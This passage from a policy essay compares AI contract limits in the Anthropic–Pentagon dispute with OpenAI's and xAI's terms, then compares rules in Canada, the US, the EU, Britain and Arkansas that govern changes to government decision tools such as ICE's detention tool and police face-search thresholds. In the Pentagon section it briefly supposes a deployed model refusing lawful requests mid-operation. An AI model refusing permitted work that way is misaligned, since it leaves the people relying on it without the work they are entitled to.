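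OpenAI's and Anthropic's limits differ, at least for weapons. SQ Magazine reports that OpenAI's contract prohibits the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. The Pentagon writes much of that policy itself. Anthropic's ban would have applied whatever the policy required.

Less is known about the other suppliers. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Elon Musk's company xAI also accepted the Pentagon's demands. The terms of xAI's contract do not appear to be public. Google reportedly agreed to adjust its filters at the government's request and gave up any veto over use.

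These terms fall into three groups, and a contract can combine them.

| Kind of limit | Example | If officials decide that a new use is lawful | How the developer could enforce it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeats existing law or policy | OpenAI's clause on autonomous weapons | The limit may no longer apply, unless the contract fixes the rules as they stood at signing | Claim a breach of contract, if it finds out |
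| Goes beyond the law | Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans | The limit still applies | Claim a breach of contract, if it finds out |
| Has technical control behind it | Filters that OpenAI runs on its own cloud service | The developer can still block the request, though the customer may object | Block the request or suspend the service |

A clause that repeats the law gives the developer its own grounds for complaint if the government breaks that law, but it does little to prevent lawful uses that the developer considers dangerous.

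Anthropic had the stricter wording but almost no technical control. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the monitoring could not block anything. At the appeal hearing, Katsas asked why Anthropic had not built the ban on autonomous warfare into the model. Its lawyer replied that this was not currently possible, Courthouse News reports. For example, the same request to identify the vehicles in a photograph might come from an analyst writing a report or from software about to fire a missile.

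OpenAI accepted the broader wording but kept the power to run its own filters. In *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War*, reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the company criticises competitors that rely mainly on usage policies in national security work. In a memo to employees, Amodei called OpenAI's protections "safety theater". That seems too harsh if the filters work as OpenAI describes, because they could block some requests that Anthropic would never have seen.

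If the Pentagon mainly worried that a supplier could interrupt an operation, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried it more than Anthropic's. OpenAI's own promises could also conflict. If a filter blocks something that the Pentagon's lawyers consider lawful, the company will have to choose between its safety rules and the Pentagon's reading of "all lawful purposes".

### The Pentagon's case

The government's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

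1. Elected officials, subject to Congress and the courts, decide what the military may do.
2. A contract that is stricter than the law lets a company block operations those officials have lawfully approved.
3. Troops may come to depend on a model, so a refusal during an operation could cost lives.
4. The Pentagon should therefore insist on every lawful use and keep suppliers that refuse out of its systems.

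Joel Thayer, a lawyer whose organisation filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeal, accepts that a company may decline the Pentagon's business. But in the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, he objects to a company that wants to be embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The appeals court took a similar view, concluding that the president and the defence secretary must decide how to balance the risks (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

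The best reply is that a limit agreed before the sale is not a veto over operations, because the buyer knows what the product excludes and can use something else for those jobs. According to Canadian Lawyer, the Pentagon also argued that the bans were unnecessary because legislation or military policy already covered the banned uses. If so, the bans should have added very few restrictions.

The Pentagon still had a reason to object, because the bans were open to interpretation. "Mass surveillance" has no precise boundary, and a company might think a programme crosses it when government lawyers do not. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a meeting on 4 December that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception. Such calls would have made the limits more flexible, but no commander would want to phone a supplier during a missile attack. Clearer definitions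 and exceptions agreed in advance would have addressed much of this concern.

The claim about interrupted operations is weaker, given that Anthropic could not access a deployed model. Claude could well have been trained to refuse some requests, but the Pentagon could check for this by testing it on the intended tasks. Even if all three premises are right, they justify choosing another supplier, and perhaps keeping Claude out of contractors' military work, but they do not explain why the federal housing finance regulator also had to stop using it.

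### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's argument is also about who bears the risk when a model does something harmful:

1. Surveillance law did not anticipate AI, so a use can be lawful and still threaten people's freedom.
2. Claude is not reliable enough to choose and attack targets by itself.
3. A seller may decide which uses it will support, and the buyer may go elsewhere.
4. Anthropic may therefore refuse the two uses, and the government should not punish it for doing so.

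The concern about surveillance law is that a language model could greatly expand surveillance without any change in the rules. Suppose an agency may lawfully read anything that people post in public. With 50 analysts, it can follow only a few thousand people closely, which protects everyone else. With a language model, it could summarise the posts, friendships and political views of everyone in the country under the same rule.

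The obvious answer is for Congress to change the law. Voters can't remove Amodei, and different companies would set different limits, some of which the public might dislike. At the hearing, Katsas raised Claude's restrictions on election denial and misinformation, which many people would find harder to defend than a ban on mass surveillance. Anthropic could reply that Congress may take years, and that officials can go ahead in the meantime if there is no limit. This is a good reason for a temporary limit on a use that would be difficult to undo, but a much weaker reason for a company to keep a ban after Congress has debated and approved the use.

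Anthropic has better standing to object on grounds of reliability, because it knows how its model fails. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic based the proposed limits on this knowledge and was not second-guessing how the Pentagon conducts operations. The Pentagon can answer that it has long experience of testing weapons and knows the conditions in which it would use them. Joint tests could settle much of this disagreement. Anthropic's objection about reliability should weaken as models become more reliable, but its objection to surveillance would get stronger as they become more capable, because they would make it easier to watch everyone.

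Anthropic is free to refuse to sell Claude for a particular use, and the Pentagon is free to refuse to buy it on those terms. But replacing a model takes time once contractors have built it into their products. Anthropic's offer to help with the transition was a reasonable response, and in any case the Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude.

It is uncertain whether blacklisting will deter other developers. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. But in an April order quoted by Reason (2026), the appeals court noted that the company might also have gained from its refusal. Claude had overtaken ChatGPT in the US app charts after the dispute. A supplier that sells mainly to governments would not have such consumer gains to offset its losses.

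### An "any lawful use" clause at ICE

Both arguments rely on people knowing which uses are lawful. In several of the older cases, officials said for years that a practice was lawful before a court disagreed.

Suppose that in 2017 ICE had used a general-purpose model to recommend who should stay in detention, under a contract that allowed any lawful use, and that officials had then edited the system prompt so that the model never recommended release. Hegseth's order covers only Pentagon contracts, so the Department of Homeland Security would have had to adopt the same term. If the developer had objected, the department would have replied that it was carrying out the president's executive order. In the actual case, no judge ordered a change for almost three years. By September 2019, the New York office alone had made about 6,900 custody decisions since ICE changed its tool.

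The ruling covered only one office's practice of refusing release. It did not establish that software without a "release" option was unlawful, so ICE could have kept the same prompt everywhere else and still claimed to comply with the contract.

The developer might have argued that "lawful" means what the law allows, regardless of what officials believe. It would then have had to prove that its own customer was in breach before any court had ruled, and the plaintiffs in New York needed years of ICE's records to make their case. If the model ran on ICE's own machines, the developer might not have known about the new prompt.

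A limit stricter than the law would have applied from the first day. Anthropic's current general policy, for instance, forbids using Claude to recommend detention, and a dispute over the legality of ICE's practice would not have changed that. But by enforcing such a limit, a private company would have obstructed an immigration policy that a newly elected president had openly announced. The government's objection is most persuasive here, although supporters of the immigration policy could not see that ICE was carrying it out partly by changing the software.

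The developer could have declined to help ICE, though it could not have stopped the agency from detaining people. A public refusal might have revealed the change a year earlier, but ICE could then have looked for a supplier with looser terms. A Pentagon office in the same position today would have at least two such suppliers, since OpenAI has agreed to "all lawful purposes" and xAI has reportedly accepted the Pentagon's demands.

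## Rules that require a changed setting to be tested, disclosed or approved

A contract that allows "any lawful use" protects people only as far as the law does, and most laws on government AI are too new to have applied to the older cases. This table shows how the rules would have applied to two changes: ICE's removal of "release" from its detention tool in 2017, and British police chiefs' decision in 2024 to lower their face-search threshold again. None of these rules bound either agency at the time.

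| Rule | Would it cover ICE's change? | Would it cover the British change? | Who could have stopped the change? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canada's directive | Yes | Probably | Officials inside the government |
| US budget office memo | Probably not | Yes | The agency's own officials |
| EU AI Act | Probably not | Yes, but it might allow the change | A national regulator |
| Proposed British law | No, it is about biometrics | Yes, but it is unclear who would set thresholds | A new watchdog, through a court |
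| Arkansas notice law | Only if a recommendation counts as a rule | Only if a threshold counts as a rule | A court |

### Canada: the broadest rule

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they start using an automated decision system, and publish the results. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, they must also update the assessment when the system's "functionality or scope" changes.

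The directive covers tools that only make recommendations, and the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that it applies to simple rule-based systems as well as AI. ICE's tool was a rule-based system that only made recommendations. Removing one of those possible recommendations changed what the tool could do, so under the directive ICE would have had to publish an updated assessment. The public might then have learned of the change in 2017 instead of a year later, although the clause on updates doesn't clearly require publication before a change takes effect.

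The British change is harder to classify. The guide's examples of changes that count include upgrading a system's analysis and using it on a different group of people, while security patches and "regular system maintenance" do not count. Neither list mentions thresholds, so an official could call a new threshold "maintenance". That would be a poor reading here, because the change greatly affected how many searches returned a possible match. The directive also binds only about 97 federal institutions, so it might not apply if local police forces, rather than a federal department, made the change.

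Nobody outside the Canadian government has to approve a change to its automated decision systems. Systems with an impact level of 2 or higher need a peer review, according to its *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. A department that cannot meet a requirement can ask a government review board for an exception.

### The United States: when a scoring tool is not AI

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), requires most US federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI, assess its effects and keep monitoring it. AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety, even if an official has the final say. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, these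 duties largely carry over from the Biden administration.

The memo defines a "significant modification" as a change that "meaningfully alters" the AI's impact and makes earlier evaluations misleading. An agency's impact assessment must include a plan to reassess the system after such a change. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign it to accept the risk.

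A federal police agency that lowered its face-search threshold as far as British police did would probably have to go through this process. But British police chiefs would have learned little from a new test, since the National Physical Laboratory had already measured the bias at a range of thresholds. The signature might have mattered more, because one official would have had to accept that bias in writing. The public still might not have known, because the memo doesn't require agencies to publish their assessments.

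Under the memo, risk assessments for immigration detention are presumed to be high-impact, but its definition of AI excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". ICE officials wrote the detention tool's points and tables themselves, so the tool probably falls outside the memo. Some members of Congress evidently considered it AI, since a December 2024 letter from the Office of Rep. Grijalva (2024) listed it among the AI tools they wanted the Department of Homeland Security to suspend.

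This exclusion wrongly favors points an agency made up over points derived from data. The memo probably doesn't apply to ICE's tool, because ICE made the points up. It would apply if ICE had used a machine-learning model to derive the same points from records of who missed their hearings. It would also apply if ICE typed the same points into a language model's system prompt, because the memo's definition includes generative AI.

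Even for covered tools, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". British police chiefs, whose forces complained of lost leads, could have made that argument. The AI officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver where the law allows. Intelligence agencies do not have to follow the risk rules, and the memo excludes national security systems. The memo creates no rights for the public, so a migrant could not sue solely because ICE had ignored it.

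An agency can avoid most of these duties without a waiver if it decides that a tool is not high-impact. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the tool. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *OMB's AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies* and reports that several had met the requirements, while others had reclassified tools or were still working to comply. It found that the Department of Energy had reclassified two tools, including Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Reclassifying Copilot may have been correct, since many employees use such assistants for routine office work.

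The Department of Homeland Security's record is more worrying. In 2024 it first classified 33% of its AI uses as affecting safety or rights, then cut the share to 20% after downgrading several immigration tools, according to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*. One critic told FedScoop in 2026 that the department was still inconsistent about giving written reasons for downgrades. FedScoop also reported that in January 2026 ICE was using its facial recognition app, Mobile Fortify, while still working on the impact assessment.

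Friedler (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, argues that principles like these need "intermediate instruments", practical tools that turn them into procedures. One such tool could be a list of changes that always require a new assessment, such as lowering a threshold, changing a default or removing a possible recommendation. Officials would then have less discretion to decide that a change was too small to assess.

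Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* describes a second OMB memo, on how agencies should buy AI, as a complement to the first. Better contracts can help an agency find out when a supplier alters a tool. But in both test cases the government side made the change, and a contract would have restricted it only if the supplier had insisted.

### The European Union: what the instructions allow

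The EU's AI Act divides duties between deployers and "providers", who develop a system or put it on the market. A provider must assess a high-risk system before release and again after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that was not foreseen in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the act or alters its intended purpose. A police force or immigration agency that makes such a change takes on the provider's duties. An agency also takes on these duties if it adapts a general-purpose model to a high-risk use, such as recommending who should stay in detention.

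Lowering a face-search threshold might not be a substantial modification, because the software is built to let customers adjust it. If the provider had assessed thresholds from 0.7 to 0.9, a police force could move from 0.85 to 0.75 without triggering a new assessment. But deployers must also follow the provider's instructions for use. If those set a minimum of 0.8, using a threshold of 0.75 would break the law.

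Under this rule, Amazon's advice that police use a threshold of at least 99% could have been binding if Amazon had put it in the instructions. But the rule gives providers a reason to write permissive instructions, since police may prefer to buy software that leaves the choice to them.

ICE's tool would probably be exempt for the same reason as in the United States. The act is not meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written by people. If the tool were covered, ICE would probably count as its provider. Providers of high-risk migration systems carry out the assessment themselves, so ICE could have approved its own change.

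The act also makes exceptions for law enforcement. Police and migration agencies register their high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see. Police generally need authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority to search for a suspect's face in recorded footage. They do not need it for a first attempt to identify a suspect from facts directly linked to the crime, and many searches of CCTV stills are of this kind. Even when they need authorisation, it covers the use of the system in an investigation and would not require anyone to approve a new threshold.

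None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for law enforcement systems, among others, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics and migration systems under the same date. Systems already in use may have longer, because the original act gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring them into line, unless someone significantly changed the design first. An agency could argue that a new threshold does not change the design.

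### Britain: a watchdog without a clear power over thresholds

Computer Weekly reports that, before proposing a new law, the British government told a parliamentary committee that police were meeting their equality duty in live facial recognition because independent experts tested the algorithms. The 2024 reversal in retrospective searches shows why testing is not enough, because the police acted on the laboratory's finding of bias and then privately reversed their decision.

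On 4 November 2026 the government announced a law on police use of facial recognition and similar technology. The plans in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) include mandatory independent testing for bias, a statutory code of practice and an independent watchdog. In extreme cases, enforcement action by the watchdog could lead a court to ban a force from using the technology.

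The announcement does not mention thresholds, and it is unclear who would set them. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans but asked who would judge whether each technology was effective and acceptable, and how national technical standards would "emerge". In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he also asked what the law itself would contain and what would be left to the code.

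These details would decide whether police could repeat the 2024 reversal. If the code limited how much error rates could differ between groups, police chiefs would break it by choosing a threshold that pushed the difference above the limit, and the watchdog could act. If the code required only that software be tested, they could lower the threshold as before, because the laboratory had already tested the software. The watchdog would also need to know that the threshold had changed. In the 2024 case, the data protection regulator did not find out about the bias for more than a year.

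Webster had asked for more in the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *BSCC Response to Home Office Consultation*, which proposed that an independent regulator authorise high-risk activities in advance. If those activities included lowering a threshold known to produce biased results, police chiefs would have needed approval from outside the police before changing it.

EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the government plans to include the new rules in a Police Reform Bill, which will cover England and Wales. The bill had not reached Parliament when Webster made his statement on 17 November. The Home Office expects forces to start using the new Idemia algorithm in 2027, so police may choose its first threshold before the watchdog exists.

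### Arkansas: a formula that needed public notice

In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court used an ordinary law about government rules to uphold a temporary order against an algorithm that set disabled people's hours of state-funded home care. The department had relied on nurses to assess how many hours each person needed before it switched to the algorithm. The people who sued said their hours fell by an average of 43%.

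The *2016 Arkansas Code* requires an agency to give at least 30 days' notice before "the adoption, amendment, or repeal of a rule". The notice must describe the change and explain how people can respond. On 14 May 2018, Judge Wendell Griffen ruled that the department had not given adequate notice and barred it from using the formula until it had properly adopted the rules.

According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018), the department appealed and proposed an emergency rule allowing the formula, and a legislative committee approved the rule the same week. The State of Arkansas' *Arkansas Administrative Rules* lists the rule's filing date as 18 May, four days after the ruling. The judge had based the decision on inadequate notice, so it did not require the department to show that the formula gave people enough care.

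A similar challenge to ICE's change would have been harder. Federal agencies must usually give notice of new rules too, but Congress exempted general statements of policy. The Arkansas formula determined how many hours a person received, whereas ICE could have argued that its tool only advised supervisors, who were free to release anyone. Detainees could have answered that officers almost never rejected a recommendation to detain, so the advice worked much like a rule. A court might have accepted that argument, but detainees could not have brought the challenge without knowing that the tool had changed.

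An Arkansas-style rule would have required the British police to keep the higher threshold for at least another month while the public and the regulator responded. It would also have delayed the original increase by a month, because a duty to give notice of every change slows protective changes as well as harmful ones.

### Logs, published settings and repeat tests

An agency could adopt several technical aids without a new law. The simplest is a version log, a dated list of every change to a tool. An entry for ICE's 2017 change would have needed only the old and new lists of possible recommendations, the reason for the change and the name of the official who approved it.

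ICE had a version history of its tool but kept it secret. A public log would have saved researchers years of requests and lawsuits, but it would not by itself have stopped ICE from changing the tool.

US federal agencies' closest thing to a public log is the annual inventory of AI uses that OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires, with limited exceptions. The website *AI Use Case Inventory* lets visitors compare the Department of Homeland Security's 2025 list with a revised version of its 2024 list. Comparing lists can show that the department has downgraded a tool, but ICE could rewrite a detention tool's scoring while the tool's entry stayed the same.

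Some police forces publish the setting itself. London's Metropolitan Police reports that its threshold for live facial recognition was at least 0.6 until July 2024, when the force changed it to 0.64, the figure the National Physical Laboratory recommends. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* notes that police can still lower such thresholds without asking a judge. But because the force publishes its figure, anyone can compare it with the laboratory's advice.

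Repeating a test after a setting changes can alert an agency to a mistake, but it can restrain a deliberate policy only if someone else sees the result and has the power to object. For a scoring tool, an agency can run the same past cases through the old and new versions and count how many outcomes change. ICE could have confirmed in an afternoon that its new version would not recommend releasing anyone the old version had recommended releasing. But if ICE wanted to stop recommending release, that result would have shown that the change worked.

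The software could also alert its developer whenever a customer lowers a threshold or removes a check. No such alert is known to have operated in the older cases, although Amazon could have built one into its service. An alert would have been useless for ICE's tool because the agency controlled the scoring rules. In Britain, Cognitec might have responded to an alert by warning police chiefs about the bias or offering its newer software, but the chiefs already knew about the bias and the company had no authority over their threshold.

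### Secrecy, speed and gaming

Agencies often object that publishing their settings would expose sensitive operations. OMB's memo tells agencies to release their AI code where practicable, but lets them withhold it if, among other reasons, release would create an "identifiable risk" to the agency's mission or operations, which almost any police force could claim. Canada's guide takes a narrower approach to national security systems, encouraging departments to follow every requirement except those that could reasonably harm national security. An agency might therefore withhold a sensitive detail but still publish its assessment. The Home Office and police chiefs could likewise have kept the face-search threshold from the public while telling the regulator what it was and when it changed.

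The argument about speed is stronger. British forces said they were losing leads, and each month's delay might have left some offenders free. Agencies also need to fix errors quickly. If ICE found that its software was wrongly denying people bond hearings, it would be absurd to keep them detained for another 30 days while the agency gave notice of the correction. A better rule would let an agency make an urgent change at once if it told a regulator the same day. The change would expire after a few weeks unless the regulator approved it. Under this rule, police chiefs could have responded to the forces' complaints in October 2024, but would soon have had to produce a count of the true matches lost.

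Disclosing a tool's settings creates a serious risk of gaming only for some tools. If a benefit office announced that it never investigated claims under £500 a month, some people would claim £499. A prisoner who knows how PATTERN awards points might avoid disciplinary offences to earn a better score, which is behaviour a prison should want. A migrant cannot change the date of a past border crossing, and learning that ICE's tool can no longer recommend release does not help anyone avoid detention. A burglar can wear a mask to avoid a face match whether the threshold is 0.7 or 0.9.
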